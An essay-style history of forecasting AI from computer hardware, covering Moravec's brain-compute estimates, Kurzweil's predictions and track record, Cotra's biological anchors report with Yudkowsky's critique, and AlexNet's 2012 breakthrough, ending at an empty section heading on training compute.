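# Forecasting AI from computer hardware: Moravec, Kurzweil and the change of opinion since 2012

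## Moravec's 1998 forecast of brain-level hardware by the 2020s

Hardware-centric forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict that an AI capability will arrive when enough computing power becomes affordable. The forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain performs, then extrapolates the falling price of computers to estimate when a machine will match it at an affordable price. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra later built on this idea.

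Such a forecast depends on three assumptions. The first is that someone can work out how much compute (the amount of calculation a computer performs, or can perform, on a task) a human-level mind needs. The second is that the price of compute will keep falling at a rate one can project decades ahead. The third is that researchers will find the right programs soon after they can afford the machines to run them.

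When Moravec started work at Stanford in the early 1970s, only a minority of AI researchers believed that software would follow hardware. Most pursued symbolic AI, which is built from rules and facts that people write down rather than learned from data. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, championed a version called logical AI. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) describes a logical AI program as one that stores its goals and its knowledge of the world as sentences in a mathematical language, and chooses actions by inferring that they serve those goals. MYCIN, a 1974 example of the wider symbolic approach, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. McCarthy rated it above medical students and practicing doctors as long as users respected its limits, but it had no representation of patients, hospitals or death.

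McCarthy blamed the slow progress on missing theory. In 2007 he still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do what a person does easily, its programmers have failed to understand the task. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy's joke that the field was short of two Newtons and three Einsteins. On this view, hardware price trends are little help in forecasting AI, because nobody can predict when the missing theory will be found.

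Moravec's work on computer vision led him to doubt that existing computers were fast enough for AI. His program for steering a vehicle past obstacles with a television camera took several minutes to process each frame. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) calculated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations a second to a million-point image. The PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the day, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower. Moravec expected that within about ten years, a million dollars would buy enough computing to close the gap.

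### From the retina to the brain

Two decades later Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked the estimate out afresh. He measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and he began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Physiologists understand its function well, and roboticists had already written programs that do similar work. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, each carrying the signal for an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program spends about 100 instructions on one such detection. Hence:

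1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by this ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The last step is the least precise. Moravec describes the retina as under a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, which implies only that the brain-to-retina ratio is 30,000 or more. The total also assumes very efficient software. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec conceded is probably too little to simulate a neuron. He was estimating the computing power needed for programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons accomplish together. Nobody had written such programs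 for most of the brain, so his hardware estimate depends partly on a guess about software.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its 256 special-purpose chips examined 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS while playing chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and he counted the match as support for his estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have been just as plausible and would have implied a brain of nearly a billion MIPS. McCarthy instead concluded from chess that programmers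 had substituted calculation for understanding, and that a program based on better theory would need far less calculation.

Moravec's own answer had moved over the years, as his 2004 account shows.

| When | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Machine and date expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching events in the brain | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
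| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Moravec made the 1980s estimate for his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later criticized. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so Moravec later switched from counting cells to comparing volumes, which raised his estimate tenfold.

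Anders Sandberg questioned that decision in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson et al., 1998). The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, so the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But a smaller ratio gives a brain of 1 to 10 million MIPS, so on this count Moravec's figure is ten to a hundred times too large.

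Sandberg also made a separate estimate based on the cortex. Its cells form about 10^8 columns, groups of around a hundred neurons that act as a unit. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links, and at 100 signals a second they carry 10^16 events per second. One instruction per event makes 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's number. Moravec answered that switching events are a poor measure of computation, because the same result can take many or few of them. He defended using volume because two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favor the most computation per unit of tissue. But he granted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain. The exchange leaves a range of 10^12 to 10^16 operations per second, with no experiment to narrow it.

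### The price curve

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to exceed the computing power of the human brain within a decade, but he based his date for human-level AI on much cheaper hardware. He reasoned that a machine that can do whatever a person can makes economic sense only when it costs less than a person, and he set the threshold at about $1,000 for the "brain".

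To estimate when brain-level hardware would arrive, Moravec plotted the MIPS per $1,000 of 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. This figure had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. In his replies to Hanson, Moravec took 100 MIPS as the baseline workstation. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there requires a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. Starting in 1998, that would take until 2018 at one doubling every 12 months, 2028 at 18 months and 2038 at 24 months. All three rates come from Moravec's own history of the curve. The economist William Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that performance grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, which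 means it doubled roughly every 19 months. At that rate, the date would be about 2030.

Errors in the brain estimate affect the forecast less. Sandberg's hundredfold higher figure adds fewer than seven doublings, so it delays the date by seven to thirteen years. The method's main strength is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still predict the date to within a generation, provided the price of computing keeps falling.

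Moravec knew that many engineers expected the growth in computing power to stop. They had said so in the mid-1970s, when the details on chips approached 3 micrometers, and again in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometers. He replied that solutions to the earlier crisis had sat in research laboratories for years until the industry needed them, and he expected components that exploit quantum interference to provide the next solution. He thought the doubling time might even shrink further.

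### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Anyone making such a forecast had to explain why AI had achieved so little while computers improved so much. Moravec argued that AI researchers had not benefited from faster hardware, because spending per machine fell as fast as the machines improved. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, yet the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, which he equated with less than the brainpower of an insect. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), which summarizes a chapter from his book *Robot*, traces the fall from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade.

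In 1990, 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in a cheap personal computer, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. Moravec's 1976 essay had implied that something close to a PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS, would cost about a dollar by then, so his price was too low by a factor of several hundred. From 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. With this added power, programs read printed text and recognized speech, and robots drove across country.

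Moravec's best evidence came from his own specialty, computer vision. At 1 MIPS a vision program could track a white line, at 10 MIPS it could follow a gray-scale patch, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. His example from mathematics is less convincing. In 1996 the program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that had been open for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken just under five years, which is slow but possible for a problem that old, so something besides speed had held the proof back.

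Hanson raised two objections. He first asked whose computer determines how fast AI progresses. If it is the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it is the best machine available to anyone in the field, Moravec had to show that its power had also stayed the same, and he had given no figures for it.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these areas needed so much computing, and had instead worked on problems where they thought the bottleneck was how much a program knows. The *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, an application for military research funds, supports Hanson's account, since it places the field's most important problems in the use of many kinds of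 knowledge within one system. If knowledge is the bottleneck in those problems, faster machines give no particular reason to expect progress on them.

Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that the cheaper substitutes were disappointing. He had spent a 1992 sabbatical adapting a robot program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Delays in passing data between the processors limited him to about 40 effective MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop workstation. He estimated that pooling the equipment of 99% of AI sites for use by the remaining 1% would have gained that 1% about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the pooling would have been worthwhile even with that cut, and asked whether he endorsed it.

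Moravec responded with a small model, which assumes that a researcher and a 100 MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the price of computing halves every year, and that AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with one workstation each succeed in year 20. Dismissing half of them and doubling the computing of the rest moves the date to year 19. With 125 researchers it is year 17, and with ten, each running a $10 million supercomputer, it is year 14. The model understates the gain because the saved salaries go unspent. But Moravec did not believe the last case. He wrote that ten people could not make enough attempts, because discoveries depend partly on luck and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

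That is a large concession, because if the number of attempts matters, hardware alone does not determine the date. Hanson said the missing piece was a function relating successful discoveries to both computing power and the number of researchers. He added that without a penalty for adding many workers at once, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap, then immediately hire millions of people.

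Moravec held that McCarthy and the other founders of symbolic AI had made a "giant mistake" in copying only the conscious surface of thought. He thought the unconscious skills beneath it require trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether those terabytes would be gathered as fast as hardware improved. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and claimed only that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances". He expected a commercial robot industry to collect the data. Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, pointed out that the "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, yet little came of it.

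### The forecast in 2026

Checking the price forecast requires adjusting for inflation and converting units. FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* for Minneapolis–St Paul rose from 158.3 in 1998 to 299.9 in 2024. Allowing for two more years of inflation, $1,000 in 1998 is equivalent to roughly $2,000 in 2026.

Graphics processors (GPUs) now provide the cheapest calculation. They do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks, as the image-recognition network AlexNet showed in 2012. Manufacturers rate GPUs in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers they can do per second. In January 2025, according to The FPS Review, Nvidia's RTX 5090 was about to go on sale at $1,999 and the RTX 5080 at $999. CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils GeForce RTX 5090, 5080, 5070 Ti and 5070 GPUs* gives their speeds as 104.8 and 56.3 trillion FLOP/s. At list price,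 the RTX 5090 therefore delivered Moravec's 10^14 operations a second for about twice his $1,000, five years before his deadline.

Graphics card prices have since risen. Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026) reported that the RTX 5080 sold in October for more than the larger card had cost at launch, so the same money bought 56 trillion operations a second, about half of Moravec's figure. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported a 35% rise in graphics card prices within three months. Even at the higher price, the RTX 5080's speed is about 19 doublings from the 100-MIPS baseline, or one every 18 months since 1998. The yearly doubling of the late 1990s did not last, but Moravec's date still held because he had allowed some margin.

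MIPS and FLOP/s can be compared only roughly. A MIPS rating covers all of a program's instructions, including those that move data or choose between branches, and it varies with the mix. Moravec took his recent figures from benchmark programs that exercise the whole machine, whereas a GPU's rating is a theoretical peak for arithmetic alone. The RTX 5080 has 10,752 cores running at 2.62 billion cycles a second, and its rating of 56 trillion operations a second counts a combined multiplication and addition in each cycle as two operations. Counting them as one instruction would halve the figure. Programs that cannot keep every core busy achieve much less, as Moravec found with the Connection Machine. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs* also lists 1.8 quadrillion operations a second for the same card, 32 times the standard rating, when it works with four-bit numbers and skips zeros.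 These ambiguities amount to a factor of about ten either way, or a few years on the price curve.

Moravec's forecast was more clearly wrong about memory. He assigned one byte to each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, for a total of 100 million megabytes. He expected computers to keep their usual ratio of about one megabyte per MIPS. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080* lists 16 gigabytes of memory on the card, about one six-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

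Cheap hardware also did not bring humanlike machines. The strongest AI models of 2026 run in data centers, and companies trained them on computers that cost far more than Moravec thought anyone would pay. He had asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available at low cost. David Villa, one of the commentators, objected that such a machine might prove that an artificial human was possible and then help design better machines. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that few people with money expected it to pay off.

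Yet the same paper gives a reason why an expensive training computer could pay for itself. Moravec noted that engineers can copy what one machine has learned into any number of others, whereas an animal learns only for itself. He expected factories to use large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to process large training sets and distill the results into programs for less powerful machines. Companies now produce AI models in much the same way. The approach also weakens the case for the $1,000 threshold, because a developer who can sell a million copies does not have to wait until the training computer costs less than one worker.

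Moravec also predicted the order in which computers would match human abilities. He pictured those abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by rising computer power. Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within about half a century. He argued that people find the abilities on the peaks easy because they mattered for survival over a very long time.

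Much of this has held up. AI systems in 2026 prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, while robots still trail people at moving about and handling objects in unfamiliar places. But theorem proving was harder than it looked in 1998. EQP found its proof on a 50 MIPS computer, but AI took on research mathematics across many fields only with models trained in data centers. Written social interaction came early. Chatbots hold fluent conversations on almost any subject, while robots lag well behind at tasks such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. Programs had an enormous written record to learn from, but no comparable record of how people use their hands.

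## Later forecasts from brain estimates: Kurzweil and Cotra

Ray Kurzweil worked from the same two quantities as Moravec, the computing power of a brain and the price of a calculation. But he thought the falling price resulted from a general law of technology, which *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out in full. He argued that in both evolution and technology, each stage supplies the tools for building the next, so progress multiplies by a constant factor in each period. He also argued that success attracts money, so the growth rate itself should rise.

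Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate, which he estimated in 1975 as every two years. Kurzweil plotted calculating speed per $1,000 for 49 machines from the whole twentieth century, and found exponential growth long before anyone made a chip. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the fifth technology in the series, which followed electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil accepted that each technology can be improved only so far. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth.

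The doubling time had also shortened, from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2001. Kurzweil explained this with a small model. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and better computers help engineers add to that knowledge faster:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

These equations give ordinary exponential growth. If total spending on computers also grows exponentially and speeds up the accumulation of knowledge, the result is a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially.

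Nobody can measure W, so the practical test is the curve that Kurzweil fitted to his data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 10^17 for 2026. That is about 60 times the four-bit rating of the RTX 5080, which costs roughly as much after inflation, and about 1,800 times its standard rating. Computing kept getting cheaper, but the acceleration he built into the law did not continue.

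Kurzweil also cited a list of milestones, from the first cells to the internet, that arrive at ever shorter intervals. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter on Kurzweil, objects that his chart of them shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. People also tend to divide recent history more finely than ancient history, which would produce the same pattern.

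### The dates 2019, 2029 and 2045

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its connections:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure. In the book's chapter on 2019, a machine of that power costs $4,000 in 1999 dollars, but in the chapter on hardware it is a $1,000 personal computer "by around the year 2020". Kurzweil derived the first price in an endnote. He started with a specialized neural computer of 1997, which performed 2 billion connection calculations a second for $2,000, and assumed its speed would double every year. By 2019 that gives 8 × 10^15 for $2,000, or 1.6 × 10^16 for $4,000. By the same arithmetic, a $1,000 machine would reach that speed in 2021. He calculated that an ordinary personal computer would reach it in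 2025.

The hardware Kurzweil predicted did not arrive on time. In 2026, $4,000 in 1999 money is worth about $8,000, enough for four RTX 5080 cards. Together they deliver about a ninetieth of his figure on the standard rating and about a third on the four-bit rating. The four-bit comparison is arguably fairer, since he had in mind simple, repetitive calculations. His main mistake was assuming a doubling every year. At one doubling every 18 months, the 22 doublings he counted from 1997 would have taken until 2030.

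Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he expected the software to take about a decade longer. He predicted human-level AI in 2029, when he thought a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on this prediction.

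Kurzweil based his date for the software on brain science. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, traces the date to two trends in his 2005 book. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and Kurzweil expected working models of the brain to follow soon after the data. But sharper scans do not show how much researchers still have to understand, and his argument does not estimate this. The software that eventually worked drew little on brain scans. In 2001 Kurzweil had also suggested training large neural networks and having computers read all the world's literature, which is closer to what happened, but he considered copying the brain the most compelling route.

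The 2045 date comes from a separate calculation. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and yearly spending on computing to reach $10^12. One year's spending would then buy:

($10^12 ÷ $10^3) × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second

By 2005 Kurzweil had lowered his estimate of the brain's capacity to 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains would then total 10^26, which the new machines built each year would match. He did not call this the Singularity, his term for technological change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history, because he thought it would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. The same yearly spending would then buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he dated the Singularity to that time.

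Going from 10^17 to 10^26 between 2032 and 2045 requires 30 doublings, or about one every five months. At one doubling a year, the growth would take until 2062, and at one every 18 months, until 2077. Kurzweil thought specialized chips and idle computers on the internet might raise the early-2030s figure to 10^20, but even then the price of computing would have to halve every eight months. Elsewhere in the same book, he predicted that $1,000 of computing would exceed all human brains in 2050.

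Kurzweil's billionfold threshold is a judgment that his calculation doesn't support. AI Impacts asked why the early 2030s would not already be disruptive, if the machines built each year by then matched the computing capacity of all humanity. A reader who accepts Kurzweil's hardware figures could as easily date the Singularity to 2032 as to 2045.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has defended his dates partly by citing his past accuracy. In January 2010 he reviewed 108 predictions from the 1999 book, many of them about life in 2009. He counted 89 as entirely correct and another 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94%. Later that year he put his accuracy at 86%.

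The journalist John Rennie disputed such scores in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and maintained that they were. Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6% of chips outside the memory market by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted displays built into eyeglasses. He defended this prediction by saying that a few existed and that he had never called them common, a standard that almost any prediction about a product would meet once someone sold a prototype.

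Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had nine volunteers score Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how he divided the text into 172 statements, which the volunteers assessed in random order. Their ratings split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

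The predictions for 2019 did worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers rated 105 statements that Armstrong drew from the book on a five-point scale from true to false. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 ratings. About half of these were "false" and another 15% "weakly false", while "true" and "weakly true" received about 12% each. The raters were unanimous on five statements, all rated false and all about virtual reality or lifelike telepresence.

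These totals are a poor guide to whether the 2029 date is right. Many of the statements depend on one another, so a single mistake about virtual reality counts several times. Most of them also concern consumer products, whose success depends on what people want to buy. Kurzweil did better where computing speed was the main obstacle. *Machines of Loving Grace* credits him with predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and it happened three years before that. The scores do show that his stated confidence should be given less weight.

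Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, repeats his earlier dates of 2029 and 2045. At the South by Southwest festival that year, he predicted that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a year of life expectancy for each year they lived. In 2009 he had wrongly predicted that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of 40 by 2024.

### Allen's objection

In the 2011 essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed that better hardware would lead to human-level software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarizes the argument. Human-level software would have to come from a scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. He argued that brain science advances through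 irregular discoveries, such as the finding that adult brains can rewire themselves, and that each advance exposes further complexity, a problem he called the "complexity brake". Even a perfect brain scan would be of little use without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. He also saw no sign of exponential improvement in AI research.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the 2005 book. He replied that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain looks, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. On software, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

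The planning example refutes any claim that software always lags behind hardware, but it concerns a problem that programmers already knew how to state and solve. In 2011 nobody knew how to do this for general intelligence. The genome argument is also incomplete, because a short genome may specify a brain that still needs decades of experience to become capable. AI Impacts judged that Allen had not made his case either, because he gave no measure of how fast the two fields were moving or how far they had to go. Developers have since made most progress by building from scratch, the route Allen listed last, without the understanding of the brain that both men discussed.

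### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to account for software as well as hardware. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train a brain-like system, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the compute needed to run one. If developers can obtain the software by training a large enough network, a forecaster can estimate how much compute the training requires and project when someone will be able to afford it. Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

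The report estimates this training compute by comparing it with several biological quantities, which it calls "anchors". The smallest is the computation a brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. The largest is everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. Cotra put that at about 10^25 FLOP/s for a billion years, or roughly 10^41 FLOP. At 2020 prices of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the smallest anchor would cost $10 million and the largest $10^24, about ten billion times the yearly output of the world economy.

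Three anchors between these extremes assume a neural network that needs about as much compute to run as a brain. They differ in the "horizon", which is how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. To estimate training compute, Cotra multiplied the compute per second of experience by the horizon in seconds and by the number of trials. Cotra extrapolated the number of trials from how existing networks learn. Cotra then assigned each anchor a probability.

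| Anchor | What determines the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
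| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since they evolved | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors applies. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because training with 10^24 FLOP was already almost affordable in 2020. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022 to train its language model PaLM, which did not transform the world.

Cotra projected three trends to turn these amounts into dates. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. While all three trends continued, they would multiply the effective compute of the largest run nearly ten thousandfold per decade. The probability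 of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that developers could afford by that year. Cotra's result was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

Cotra was more open about uncertainty than earlier forecasters, but her report's median depends heavily on the weights, which are her judgments. Moving probability from long horizons to short ones brings the date forward by years, even if the estimates for brains and prices stay the same. Cotra made a similar change in 2022, when she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She did so because language models had proved useful after training with short horizons, and because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about transformative AI. In late 2023 she gave a median of about 13 years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs, which is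 a somewhat different milestone. The report's assumed rate of algorithmic progress also looks too slow. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had been halving about every eight months.

### Yudkowsky's criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought better weights would not help. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), he argued that the brain's use of a resource gives no information about when AI will arrive, because AI will use the resource differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that the compute AI needs depends on the method, and that nobody has yet invented the decisive methods. Forecasters would have to know those methods to calculate the requirement, and a number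 about biology is no substitute. In his view, projecting steady algorithmic progress does not solve the problem, because the projection measures improvement on tasks that existing methods can already do. Yudkowsky declined to name a year, but he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

Defenders of the method replied that compute, unlike wattage, is the fastest-changing input to AI that anyone can measure, and that adding more of it has repeatedly made AI systems better. They argued that if researchers can make up for weaker methods with more compute, even inefficiently, then a thousandfold increase makes many more methods workable, and a forecaster who ignores it discards the best evidence available. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the report mainly as a rough bound on how long transformative AI was likely to take. Yudkowsky's argument weakens that use less,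 since an unknown method that needs less compute would only make AI arrive earlier. Cotra's revisions have all been toward earlier dates.

The two sides also disagreed about Moravec's forecast. Yudkowsky said Moravec had predicted human-level AI for 2010, and presented this as a clear failure of the method. But Moravec's 1988 book gave two dates for brain-level hardware: before 2010 in a supercomputer, and 2030 in a personal computer. The second date had not yet passed.

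The correction does not remove all the error in Moravec's forecast. In 1988 he estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. IBM designed its Blue Gene/L supercomputer of 2005 to perform 36 times as many, but nobody knew how to make it think. Cotra's distinction between training and running partly explains why. Even at its full design speed, Blue Gene/L would have needed almost 90 years to perform the 10^24 operations of the lifetime anchor, which requires the least computation of any anchor in the report.

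## From AlexNet to the scaling consensus, 2012 to 2024

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. AlexNet missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The result persuaded many researchers of the value of compute, although AlexNet needed very little by the standards of the brain estimates.

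AlexNet used deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers by adjusting their internal numbers, or parameters, to fit data. The team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), describes a network with 60 million parameters that learned from 1.2 million labeled images. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, sold for playing video games. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu's history for the Computer History Museum, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025).

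The AI company OpenAI estimated the training compute in *AI and compute* (2018), assuming that the cards achieved a third of their peak speed:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second, a brain would perform as many operations as AlexNet's training required in under an hour and a half. Cotra's lifetime anchor is two million times larger than AlexNet's training computation.

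### Hardware, data and method

The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging five similar ones lowered it to 16.4%. The team then added two networks that it had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images, which lowered the rate to 15.3%. The single network is the fairest measure of the method, and it beat the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers, by eight percentage points.

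Each graphics card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, which limited the size of the network, so Krizhevsky split it across two cards. This lowered the error rate by 1.2 points compared with a smaller network on one card. The team wrote that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Moravec had made much the same argument about AI as a whole.

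Most earlier collections of labeled images held only tens of thousands. Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford built ImageNet by gathering pictures from the web and paying online workers to label them. A network that the Toronto team first trained on all 15 million images had an error rate of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a network without that training, but it also had an extra layer. DanNet, a similar network that Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained on GPUs, won four image-recognition contests in 2011, but Hsu writes that the datasets were too small for these wins to change the field. The Toronto team later called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient.

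The basic training method, which dates from the 1980s, calculates how each connection in the network contributes to the error, then adjusts the connections to reduce it. The team combined this with newer techniques. One was a simpler formula for the artificial neurons. In a test, a smaller network using it reached the same training error six times faster, equivalent to about two and a half doublings of hardware speed. Another technique, dropout, switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step. This stops the network from memorizing its examples, but roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

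This history partly supports the assumption that software follows hardware. Neural networks became much more useful once researchers had enough compute and data, about 25 years after the basic training method became popular. But the new neurons and dropout were recent inventions, and nobody could have predicted them from the price of computers.

Vision researchers had already adopted statistical learning before AlexNet, so its rivals were not symbolic AI programs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the winners of 2010 and 2011 and the runner-up of 2012, which all learned from examples how to classify images. People had designed the features they used, such as summaries of the edges in a patch of an image. AlexNet showed that a network could learn the features too.

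Some researchers doubted that the result would extend to other tasks, such as locating objects in a picture, but other groups showed within a year or two that it did. Hsu reports that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterward.

### The growth of training compute

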